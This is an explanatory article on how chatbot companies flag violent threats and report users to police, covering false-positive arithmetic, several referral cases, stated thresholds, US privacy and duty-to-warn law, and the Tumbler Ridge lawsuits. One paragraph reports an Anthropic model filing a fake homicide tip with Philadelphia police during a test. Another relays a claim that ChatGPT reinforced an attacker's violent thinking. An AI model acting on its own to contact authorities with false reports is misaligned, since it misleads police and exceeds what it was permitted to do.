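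Anthropic already has a tool that would help enforce such a rule. Its *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible API customers each time an employee views their content, with the employee's department and one of two permitted reasons, safety review or incident response. A business could use the log to spot access by an unexpected department. Consumer plans are not eligible, so neither the odd emailer nor the journalist could use it to check a personal account.

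### The arithmetic of rare events

Classifiers, like threat-assessment tools, would flag mostly harmless people because attackers are so rare. The following example shows how large this effect can be, using assumed numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

If a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in 10 million is planning an attack, 120 users are planning one. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 108 and misses 12. If it also wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless users, it flags about 12,000 of them, so only about 0.9% of the people flagged are planning an attack.

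The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of users who are planning an attack, *s* the share of planners whom the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless users whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *sp* is 0.00000009 and *f*(1 − *p*) is about 0.00001, which is more than a hundred times larger. Even raising *s* to 100% would bring the result to only 1%. To get a much better result, the company has to reduce *f*, and human review is one way to do that.

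If reviewers keep 90% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless people, about 97 planners and 120 harmless people remain, so about 45% of those remaining are planners. The table shows how much this share depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Planners flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 108 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier alone, with ten times as many planners | 1,080 | 12,000 | 8.3% |
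| More sensitive classifier: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 114 | 120,000 | 0.1% |
| Original classifier, then reviewers who wrongly keep 1% of harmless people | 97 | 120 | 45% |
| Original classifier, then reviewers who wrongly keep 10% of harmless people | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |

The 1% error rate for reviewers is probably optimistic, because the harmless chats that reach them are the ones that look most like real plans, such as a realistic thriller or a furious rant about a named boss. Reviewers also miss 11 of the planners the classifier flagged, which brings the total missed to 23.

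Reviewers read the chats of 12,000 harmless people, or about 124 for each planner who remains after review. This loss of privacy seems justified if the reviewers are discreet and the company deletes its notes on the people it clears, because a stranger reading a chat does far less harm than a murder. But sending the police to all 12,000 homes would be indefensible.

The more sensitive classifier is a harder choice because it finds six more planners, but reviewers have to read the chats of another 108,000 harmless people, or 18,000 for each extra planner. OpenAI faces this kind of choice, since O'Leary promised that it would periodically reassess its detection thresholds for violence. Lowering a threshold after a tragedy may save lives, but it increases the number of innocent people whose conversations strangers read.

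The example also leaves out time. If the classifier wrongly flagged 12,000 new people every week, reviewers would read the chats of 624,000 harmless people in a year. At 15 minutes a case, that would take about 75 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford but which is hard to call a small team. The 90% figure is also generous, because some planners never mention their plans to a chatbot, where a classifier could detect them.

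### How accurate are the real systems?

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publicise don't show this for violence. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans.

Neither percentage is an error rate for threats. The totals combine every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. Fraudsters with thousands of fake accounts may not bother to appeal, and some innocent people may not either. The figures also leave out dangerous users the system never flagged and harmless users whom reviewers didn't ban after reading their chats.

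OpenAI has published test results on a related problem, how well ChatGPT answers when a conversation turns dangerous. OpenAI reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant summaries of earlier safety-relevant context improved its share of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The improvement is useful because a model that answers more carefully may help fewer attackers. But a safe answer to the nightclub question is the same whether the user is a killer or a novelist, so the test doesn't measure whether the system can tell them apart.

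A better test would mix chats by people who later committed violence with fiction, jokes and angry venting on the same subjects. Reviewers would judge them without knowing the outcomes, and the company would publish how many chats in each group they misjudged. There would be few chats by attackers, and using them would require care for the victims' families. Harmless chats would be easy to find because every dismissed case is a candidate.

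## When do companies report users to the police?

The referral decision that has drawn the most criticism so far was OpenAI's decision not to report a ChatGPT user to the police. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the user for conversations about gun violence. After human reviewers examined the case and staff debated whether to tell the police, the company banned the account but did not report it because, as O'Leary later wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

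On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Mother Jones (2026), the attack also gravely wounded another child and left dozens of other people hurt or traumatised, and it ended with the attacker's suicide.

### The account OpenAI did not report

An attack eight months away is not imminent, so OpenAI may well have applied its rule correctly in June. But the rule fit the case poorly. Requiring imminence makes sense in an emergency, such as when a user writes that he is sitting outside his former office with a rifle. It works badly for people who move towards violence over months, and behavioural threat assessment exists largely to follow such people.

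The ban made this harder because OpenAI could no longer see what the user typed in that account, and it had not told anyone else who could keep watching. After the attack, OpenAI found the attacker's second account and gave it to the police. O'Leary did not describe the chats in it, so it is unclear whether they would have met even the old threshold.

It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones reported that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, and a report from OpenAI might have changed nothing. But what the police knew is also a good reason for a referral, because pieces of information that each look inconclusive can look urgent together. OpenAI's reviewers could see only what the user typed, while an officer can find out who else has complained about a person and whether there are guns in the house.

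Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones that they were seeing more high-risk cases involving chatbots, in workplaces as well as schools, although only a few had ended in attacks. The increase is their impression, not a count. It is plausible, if only because far more people now use chatbots, including people thinking about violence.

### OpenAI's looser threshold

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Solomon and three other ministers had met the company two days earlier and said they expected changes.

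The main change concerned what a user has to reveal. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because someone may be close to violence without ever discussing the "target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT. For example, a teenager might spend weeks admiring past massacres and mention that his uncle keeps a shotgun, but never name a school or a date. A reviewer who needed all three elements would ban him without referring the case to the police. Under the looser criteria, the reviewer could consult a mental health or behavioural expert and then refer it.

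O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police if it discovered the account today. That is easy to promise now that the outcome is known. It would be more informative to know how many of the other accounts OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 it would now refer. Referring 20 would be a modest change, but referring 20,000 would mean OpenAI had taken on a very different role.

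OpenAI probably loosened at least some of its criteria before the attack, since O'Leary wrote that the company had started to refine them with outside experts "several months ago". It is not known whether OpenAI rechecked its recent bans against the new criteria. If it had, it might have found the Tumbler Ridge account in time to report it.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police so that referrals would reach the right people quickly. It said it would work with the government on how the company judges whether a risk is imminent and credible. In April, Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge.

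### The harm from too many referrals

OpenAI had earlier argued that too many referrals also do harm. This argument was unpopular after the shooting, but it is a serious one. Armed officers may frighten a family because their son typed something horrible, and if he is in a mental health crisis, the visit could end badly. If people learn that sharing violent thoughts with a chatbot can bring the police, some of them will stop doing it. The chatbot then has no chance to calm them down, and reviewers cannot identify the few who intend violence.

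In August 2025, two months after it banned the account, OpenAI published a blog post saying it might tell the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as incensed that the company was scanning their conversations and might report them. Six months later, Canadian ministers were angry that OpenAI had not reported the account's user to the police.

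The size of the trade-off depends on how well reviewers can tell people apart. Take the earlier example of a classifier that flags 108 people who are planning attacks and 12,000 who are not. The referral rates here are again assumptions:

| Referral threshold | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Extra harmless people for each extra planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 30% of planners, 0.1% of harmless people | 32 | 12 | – |
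| Looser, with careful reviewers: 60% and 1% | 65 | 120 | About 3 |
| Looser, with less careful reviewers: 60% and 5% | 65 | 600 | About 18 |

The right threshold for reporting a user depends partly on what the police do with the report. If each referral leads to two officers asking polite questions, even 18 unnecessary visits seem justified to reach one more person who is planning a murder. Unnecessary visits do much more harm if police arrive with rifles drawn, and somebody may get hurt. A referral also doesn't guarantee that the police will stop the planner. The company can't control the police response, but it can influence it by describing the evidence accurately.

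### An ex-girlfriend, a sheriff's office and a school

The clearest legal result so far came from a case in Florida, where a man wrote to ChatGPT in March 2026 about killing his ex-girlfriend and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Palm Beach Post*, reported that he pleaded guilty in August to charges that included making written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. It is unclear exactly what he wrote or how much of the conversation OpenAI handed over.

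Referral suits this kind of case best, because the possible victim was one identifiable woman whom police could warn and protect. An attacker can also find a former partner much more easily than a chief executive. Still, the guilty plea to making threats establishes that he wrote them, but not that he would have carried them out.

The Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office had no identifiable victim, but she named a building and later mentioned a new gun. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), she sent the first message at 5:10 on a Saturday morning and the one about the gun a little after one o'clock the next night. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reported that an Anthropic reviewer judged the threat credible.

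The arrest report quotes the threat, so deputies received at least its wording. They detained her at home without incident, and she faces a second-degree felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. The court scheduled her arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The result of that hearing is unclear.

Her explanation is believable but less reassuring than it sounds, because some attackers in the Secret Service's study of attacks on public figures had recorded their intentions in diaries. An angry entry at dawn may mean nothing, but a second entry about a new gun gives an assessor something to check, because police can find out whether she bought one. No public account appears to establish whether she did.

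In the San Antonio case, police arrested a 22-year-old man over messages about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The messages were dated 11 August and appeared in what Tom's Hardware called "an Anthropic AI chat". WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) named the school as Serna Elementary and reported that the charge, making a terroristic threat, was a felony and that bail was $250,000.

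The FBI alerted the San Antonio police, but it is not clear who alerted the FBI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because few other people could have seen a private conversation with Claude. But the man could also have shown the chat to a friend or posted a screenshot, and someone who saw it could have called the FBI. Brinsa counted only two Anthropic referrals in the United States between August and the end of September, one about the sheriff's office and one about Amodei. The San Antonio case should not count as an Anthropic referral until Anthropic or the FBI confirms the source.

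### Dario Amodei "in his sights"

The other American case that Brinsa counted began when a San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The *San Francisco Standard* obtained the police report and published its story on 4 September 2026.

Anthropic called the police on Tuesday 18 August 2026, four days after the chat on 14 August. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) gives these dates, drawing on the *Standard*. Brinsa, who also used the *Standard*, describes a chat on a Friday afternoon and a call at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, which matches these dates because 14 August was a Friday. Common Dreams wrongly reported that Anthropic had called the police "last year".

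Anthropic was right to report him, and no sensible reviewer would have assumed he was joking. He had named a target and claimed to own a suitable weapon, and he lived in the city where Anthropic is headquartered. Only four months earlier, a man in Anthropic's lobby had warned of an executive's murder.

How Anthropic handled the report is harder to defend. A man who already has a rifle could attack over the weekend. Waiting until Tuesday morning was reckless if a reviewer read the message on Friday, and if nobody read it until after the weekend, Anthropic's review was too slow for emergencies. A spokesperson told the *Standard* that the episode showed the company's safeguards "working as intended", which doesn't explain the delay. Bodyguards may have heard about the threat sooner.

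The larger problem is that the police had to rely on Anthropic's description of a threat against itself. According to Boguslaw, the company declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. Common Dreams reported that it instead told them the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", a much broader threat than having one executive in his sights. Other messages in the chat may have supported that description, but officers could not check.

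Privacy is a reason to withhold the full messages, since a long conversation with Claude may cover a user's marriage or illness as well as his threats. Police who want all of it can ask a judge for a warrant. But Anthropic could have sent only the few sentences that alarmed its reviewers, just as someone who calls the police about a threatening letter normally hands over the letter.

Withholding the messages could also have hurt either the police or the man. If he was dangerous, police had less evidence for an arrest or a search warrant. If he was joking, as he told the *Standard*, the surrounding conversation was his best defence, and he may have lost access to it when Anthropic banned his account. He had not been arrested or charged by the time the story appeared. It is unclear whether police sought the messages through a court or established whether he had bought a rifle.

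### The bomb threat from South Korea

On 24 November 2026, a South Korean man in his 40s who was annoyed by Claude's answers typed "I'll go to your headquarters and blow it up" and added that he would ship the explosives as cargo. Anthropic sent the messages and information about him to the FBI, which asked South Korea's police for help.

On 2 December officers searched his apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a tactical unit on standby, and found no explosives. He told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke because he disliked its answers.

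The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reported that police closed the case. Other accounts, including International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), reported that police were still considering a criminal charge. Both can be true, since officers seem to have ended the search for an immediate danger at the man's home without deciding whether typing a threat to a chatbot is a crime in South Korea.

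The same report found no account of whether Anthropic had sent the earlier parts of the conversation or Claude's replies. These would have mattered because a threat that follows an hour of calm questions about explosives looks very different from one that follows a string of insults about a bad translation. South Korean police used an IP address to find the man's home, but it is unclear whether Anthropic provided that as well.

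Police said that Anthropic had contacted the FBI immediately, so most of the eight days between the threat and the search were probably spent passing the case between police forces. If he had shipped a bomb on the first day, the search would have come too late to stop it. International referrals are useful for catching someone who is months from acting, but they are a weak defence against an imminent threat. OpenAI's promise of direct contacts in Canada addresses part of this problem, but only for that country.

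Anthropic has not explained why it reported him, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Based on the public facts, the case for this referral is weaker than for the one about Amodei, because the man was on another continent and apparently did not claim to have a weapon. But he did mention shipping a bomb, and distance offers little protection from a parcel bomb. Telling the FBI was defensible, particularly if Anthropic also told the agency that he had been abusing the chatbot out of frustration.

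### When the company is the target

When a user threatens Anthropic or its staff, the reviewers who decide whether he is dangerous enough to report are judging a threat to their own employer and colleagues. A reviewer can be fairly detached about a threat to a stranger's workplace, but one who reads about a rifle and her own chief executive will probably be frightened. She may also worry about how it would look if she dismissed the case and turned out to be wrong.

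Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's standard doesn't depend on who the target is. The sheriff's office case closely resembles the Amodei case. Both involved a named target and a claim to have a gun, and Anthropic reported both. The South Korean case is harder to compare. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have called the FBI about a man in Namyangju who showed no sign of having a weapon but threatened to blow up an American bank because its app had annoyed him.

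Three of Anthropic's known referrals involved threats against the company itself: those about Amodei and the South Korean man, and the earlier one about the Oklahoma customer who wanted a refund. The sheriff's office case is the only confirmed Anthropic referral that protected outsiders. This could suggest that the company acts more quickly when it is in danger, but the sample is tiny, and journalists are more likely to look for threats against a famous chief executive than against a shop manager. Customers angry with a chatbot are also likely to threaten its maker.

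When a user tells a chatbot that he will attack its developer, the threat may be less predictive of violence than it appears. Direct threats are a poor guide to who will attack, and a user who tells Claude that he will attack "your headquarters" is in a sense addressing Anthropic, so his message is closer to a direct threat than to a confession to a friend. Anthropic should be at least as worried about a user who calmly asks which entrance Amodei uses.

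Eric Goldman, the law professor who warned of growing pressure to over-report, told the *Standard* that he also had some sympathy for Anthropic, because AI companies "face significant liability" if they don't report a threat and a crime follows. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, while Anthropic has faced a few days of bad publicity over the man in Namyangju. A cautious lawyer comparing these cases would advise a company to report almost everything.

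The pressure is greatest when the company is the target, since it would also be the victim of a missed attack. A few cheap safeguards would help:

- Reviewers should apply the same written threshold to threats against the company as to threats against anyone else. One way to check is to replace the chief executive's name with a stranger's and ask a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the original, whether to refer the case.

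- Someone outside the threatened group, such as an outside lawyer with experience of threat cases, should review the decision. In an emergency this can happen after the call to the police.

- The company should send the police the exact words of the threat, enough of the surrounding chat to show the tone, and any facts that point the other way.

The last safeguard matters most, because it lets the police correct the company's mistakes. It also reduces the user's privacy, since officers would see more of the conversation. But once a chat has led the police to visit a user, an inaccurate summary is usually a greater risk to him than the added context.

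An incident in July 2026 showed why a person should make the final decision to report. During an automated test, one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with Philadelphia police, and the company told them about it 81 days later, according to Freedom Bunker. Although this was a testing failure rather than a referral about a user, officers who get reports that no human has checked may become more suspicious of genuine warnings from AI companies.

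### The thresholds that companies state

OpenAI has described a standard for referring users to the police. Anthropic has mostly described when it may disclose personal data, which is different because a company can be allowed to report someone and still decide not to. The table gives the main public wording.

| Company and source | Stated standard | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, blog post of August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | Yes |
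| OpenAI, letter of February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, means and time | Yes, but reviewers have more freedom in judging it |
| Anthropic, privacy policy in force from 10 September 2026 | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property | No |
| Anthropic, report on government requests in late 2025 | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Not expressly |
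| Anthropic, policy on government requests | An emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death | Yes |

The last two rows, which cover emergency requests from the police, are stricter than the privacy policy. Anthropic may therefore need stronger grounds to answer a detective's question than to report a user unprompted, which would seem odd. One possible reason is that a reviewer has read the chat, whereas a detective may be searching without a specific suspicion or may be an impostor. Anthropic has not publicly given this explanation.

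The privacy policy is especially broad because it includes harm to property. Read literally, it would let Anthropic report a user who plans to smash the windows of an empty warehouse, since that is serious harm to property. OpenAI's standard would not cover him, because nobody would be physically harmed. The broader wording is useful in cases such as arson, where the fire can easily kill someone inside the building. A separate, stricter rule for voluntary police reports would still cover such cases but exclude vandalism like the warehouse plan.

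Anthropic withheld the messages when it made the Amodei referral, but police had the users' words after the other two referrals. The company's new privacy policy took effect in between, which may explain the change in behaviour. Other possible explanations are that Anthropic gives the FBI more than it gives a city police force, or that it learned from criticism of the August case.

Brinsa complains, largely fairly, that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. A user who reads the privacy policy would learn that Anthropic could report him for saying he has bought a rifle and is coming for someone, but not whether it would report him for saying only that he would like to go after someone. OpenAI's wording is slightly clearer on this question, but it also leaves "credible" undefined, and the looser criteria of February 2026 gave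 reviewers more discretion without disclosing the new threshold to users.

A company could publish examples of what it reports to the police without helping attackers much. It could explain, for instance, that it would normally report a user who names a target and claims to have a weapon, that it would not report fiction without some sign of a real plan, and that it asks a specialist about repeated praise for mass killers. Some attackers would learn to avoid a few phrases, but most of the people who benefited would be harmless users, such as novelists and angry customers.

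Google and Meta have long had general rules that cover more than chatbots. Google has told users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and bomb threats. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram provide for working with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither rule mentions imminence, so as written both are looser than OpenAI's. It is unclear whether the two companies apply these rules in the same way to chats with Gemini and Meta's AI assistant. A public post is also a different kind of evidence from a private conversation. It is also unclear what threshold xAI applies to its chatbot, Grok.

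## What does the law allow and require when a chat suggests violence?

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own referral thresholds. US federal law permits a company to report a dangerous user in most urgent cases but does not appear to require it. Families from Tumbler Ridge are asking American courts to hold OpenAI liable for staying silent, and the European Union already has a reporting duty that may apply to chatbots.

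### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect the emails and files that people leave with a company. Section 2702, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), bans two kinds of business from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications. One is an "electronic communication service", such as an email provider, which lets people send and receive messages. The other is a "remote computing service", such as a cloud backup company, which stores or processes data for the public. "Contents" includes the meaning of a message as well as its words, so a company can't avoid the ban by sending a summary.

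The table shows the exceptions that matter most for threats, with an invented example of each.

| Exception | Who may receive the contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of death or serious physical injury | A government body | A user says he has bought a gun and will kill his ex-girlfriend tonight |
| Protection of the provider's own rights or property | Anyone, if the disclosure is necessary | A user threatens to burn down the provider's data centre |
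| Consent of the sender or the recipient | Anyone the consent covers | A user has agreed that the provider may alert a friend |
| Intended recipient | The recipient or the recipient's agent | An email provider delivers a threat to the person it is addressed to |

To use the emergency exception, the company must believe in good faith that the danger requires disclosure "without delay". Congress limited the exception to "immediate" danger in 2001, then dropped that word a year later. So the act did not require OpenAI to look for an imminent plan before making a referral. Reporting the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 would probably have been lawful, as long as the people deciding honestly thought the danger was pressing.

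The exception fits less well in cases that develop slowly. A teenager who has praised massacres for months may seriously worry a reviewer without giving a particular reason to act today rather than next month. OpenAI now refers some users who never mention a target or a time, so some of its referrals may need a different legal basis, such as consent.

The same test applies when police make an emergency request, and the company can refuse. The law therefore does not require Anthropic's stricter wording for such requests.

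Under the emergency exception, a company can disclose messages only to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A company could tell the police about the man with the gun, but it would need another exception to tell his ex-girlfriend. It could send a Canadian user's messages to the FBI but not, under this exception, directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Anthropic reported the South Korean bomb threat to the FBI, which is consistent with this rule, although an American company would probably contact the FBI first anyway.

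The exception for rights or property would cover the threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, but it applies only to the provider's own rights or property. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader and allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to anyone's property. If the act applies to Claude, a report about a plan to smash up somebody else's empty warehouse would therefore have to rely on the user's consent.

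It is unclear how far accepting a company's privacy policy counts as consent. In a separate privacy suit, OpenAI argued that a user had agreed to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept that argument for referrals, the ban will have little effect, because each company writes its own policy and few users read it. A user who deliberately nominates a trusted contact has given much more meaningful consent.

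Congress built in one check on emergency disclosures. According to the text in FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, the attorney general must report how many accounts the Justice Department received data from through such disclosures, and summarise the basis for disclosure in cases that investigators closed without charges. Those closed cases are a rough guide to false alarms, though some will involve people who were dangerous. The requirement doesn't cover reports to local police, such as Anthropic's call to San Francisco police about Dario Amodei.

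### Does the act cover chatbots?

An email provider carries messages between other people, but someone who types into ChatGPT is writing to ChatGPT itself. On one view, this makes OpenAI the recipient, so it may show the message to the police, just as anyone may hand over a threatening letter they receive. A federal court in California reasoned similarly in *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), holding that Amazon did not become an electronic communication service merely because customers sent it information through its website.

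In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the act does cover chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end. They have also counted search queries as contents. Pfefferkorn concludes that prompts and replies are both contents, and that AI companies are at least one of the two kinds of provider. Lawyers on a 2026 panel agreed that many chatbots probably qualify as both kinds, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*.

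The web cases support the first half of this argument well, but not the second. Amazon's customers were also sending electronic communications, and Amazon still wasn't the provider. Comparing ChatGPT to cloud storage is more persuasive, because ChatGPT keeps old conversations so that users can return to them.

The act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to look at it for other purposes. OpenAI may not meet that condition, because it trains its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the act's limits because they could use customers' content for their own business. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that if the ruling stands, such companies could voluntarily disclose users'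 messages to other companies.

The California Supreme Court took up the case, but it is unclear whether the court has ruled. If the appeals court was right, a business whose contract bars OpenAI from training on its data has a better claim to the act's protection than an ordinary subscriber does.

When Homeland Security investigators sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in 2025, they cited the act as their authority. Pfefferkorn treats this as close to a concession by the government that the act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

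By mid-2026 no reported decision had directly addressed whether the act protects a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley came close on 3 December, in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI cited the act as one reason to keep the attacker's chats out of the public court file, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

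The ruling leaves open whether the act can cover chatbots. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy and did not meet it, and another company could argue the point better. If other judges go further and rule that the act excludes chatbots, OpenAI would have more freedom to report users. Users would lose their main federal protection against referrals in non-emergencies and would have to rely on state law and the company's own promises.

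### Why police can read a referral without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of someone's emails. An article in Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve the same protection. When police request a user's content, OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant or its equivalent before handing it over.

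This rule normally doesn't apply to a referral because the company did the searching. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight carrier opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again, without a warrant, at what the employees had already seen. Likewise, if an Anthropic reviewer reads a threat and sends it to the FBI, an agent can read it without a warrant.

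Police may need a warrant to search further than a private party already has. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and Google reported him although no employee had opened those files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant. The appeals court that covers California held that this search was unlawful, though some other appeals courts have ruled the opposite way on similar facts.

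*Wilson* gives companies a legal reason to have a person read a chat before reporting it, and to send only the part that person read. If a reviewer reads 10 pages and the company sends 300, a defendant can argue that police needed a warrant to read the other 290.

A private company counts as a government agent if it searches on behalf of the police. Courts in California ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or acted for its own purposes. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user over child sexual exploitation and reported him. The appeals court held that they were not government agents, because they had their own business reasons to keep such users off their services.

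He also sued both companies over the disclosure of his messages, claiming negligence and violations of the Stored Communications Act. A judge dismissed an earlier version of the suit in March 2024, and Rosenow filed a new one that May, according to the Southern District of California's *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc* (2025).

By this test, the direct police contacts that OpenAI promised Canada would not make the company a government agent in an American case, as long as it still decided whom to report. But if a detective asked OpenAI to leave a suspect's account open and pass on whatever the suspect typed, OpenAI would be searching on behalf of the police, who would probably need a warrant.

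### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

American law generally doesn't require people to prevent other people's crimes. Someone who hears a neighbour threaten to kill his wife usually has no legal duty to call the police. Courts make exceptions for certain "special relationships", and the best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but staff could easily have worked out who she was. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

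The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The court accepted that this would lead to some unnecessary warnings, but thought that saving lives justified them.

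California has since narrowed the rule. By statute, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The state's highest court found that the county had no duty to warn, partly because he had not identified a particular child.

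There is a reasonable case for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies. People tell chatbots things they once told only a therapist. According to Corley's order, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. A company may also be the only one that knows about a threat. Once its reviewers have read the chat and found it alarming, making a phone call takes almost no effort.

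A reviewer's position also differs greatly from that of a therapist, who has clinical training, meets the patient and may have a few dozen people to worry about. The reviewer has never met the user, may be unable to tell a plan from a short story, and works for a company with perhaps a billion users. If ChatGPT's reviewers gave unnecessary warnings at a rate the court could accept for therapists, the result might be many thousands of police visits. Mass shooters may also never identify a victim, so even California's rule for therapists might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge.

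A duty could also backfire, because if a company becomes liable when its staff read a chat, its lawyers may advise it to read fewer chats. Courts could remove that incentive by holding companies liable for threats they should have found, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists, but that would in effect require companies to monitor everyone's private conversations.

A narrow duty to report seems best. A company should have to tell the police when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious danger to others, but not on the basis of a classifier's score alone. Legislators would be better placed than judges to write this rule, because they can protect companies that mistakenly but honestly report a harmless user or fail to report a dangerous one, and can require companies to publish figures. Companies would still have an incentive to avoid looking for threats, though public anger after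 a missed attack would partly counter it.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

British Columbia and the Tumbler Ridge school district sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting the shooting, and selling a defective product. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that 37 other American lawsuits had already been filed over the shooting.

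The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, and that the company's leaders refused. OpenAI's explanation that it found no "credible and imminent" planning could still be true if its leaders thought the risk was credible but not imminent. But if the allegation is correct, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen violence.

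Lawyers for the families also allege that OpenAI stayed silent because reporting one case "would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. That would be a poor excuse if reviewers thought the thousands of cases were equally dangerous, but a real concern about false alarms if most were probably harmless.

Some of the claims don't depend on *Tarasoff*. A company that makes a danger worse can be liable without any special relationship, and the province says that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking. The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the deaths. The province asserts in its complaint that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but a jury might doubt this because local police already knew about other worrying behaviour. Before the filing, Lee warned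 in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the legal theory was new and faced real obstacles.

OpenAI first wants the cases moved to Canada. It argued that the victims, police, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The province replied that the most important evidence, the chats and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States, according to Capriel's *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (9 November 2026). Both are right about where the evidence is. Where the cases are heard also matters because a Canadian court would probably award much less money.

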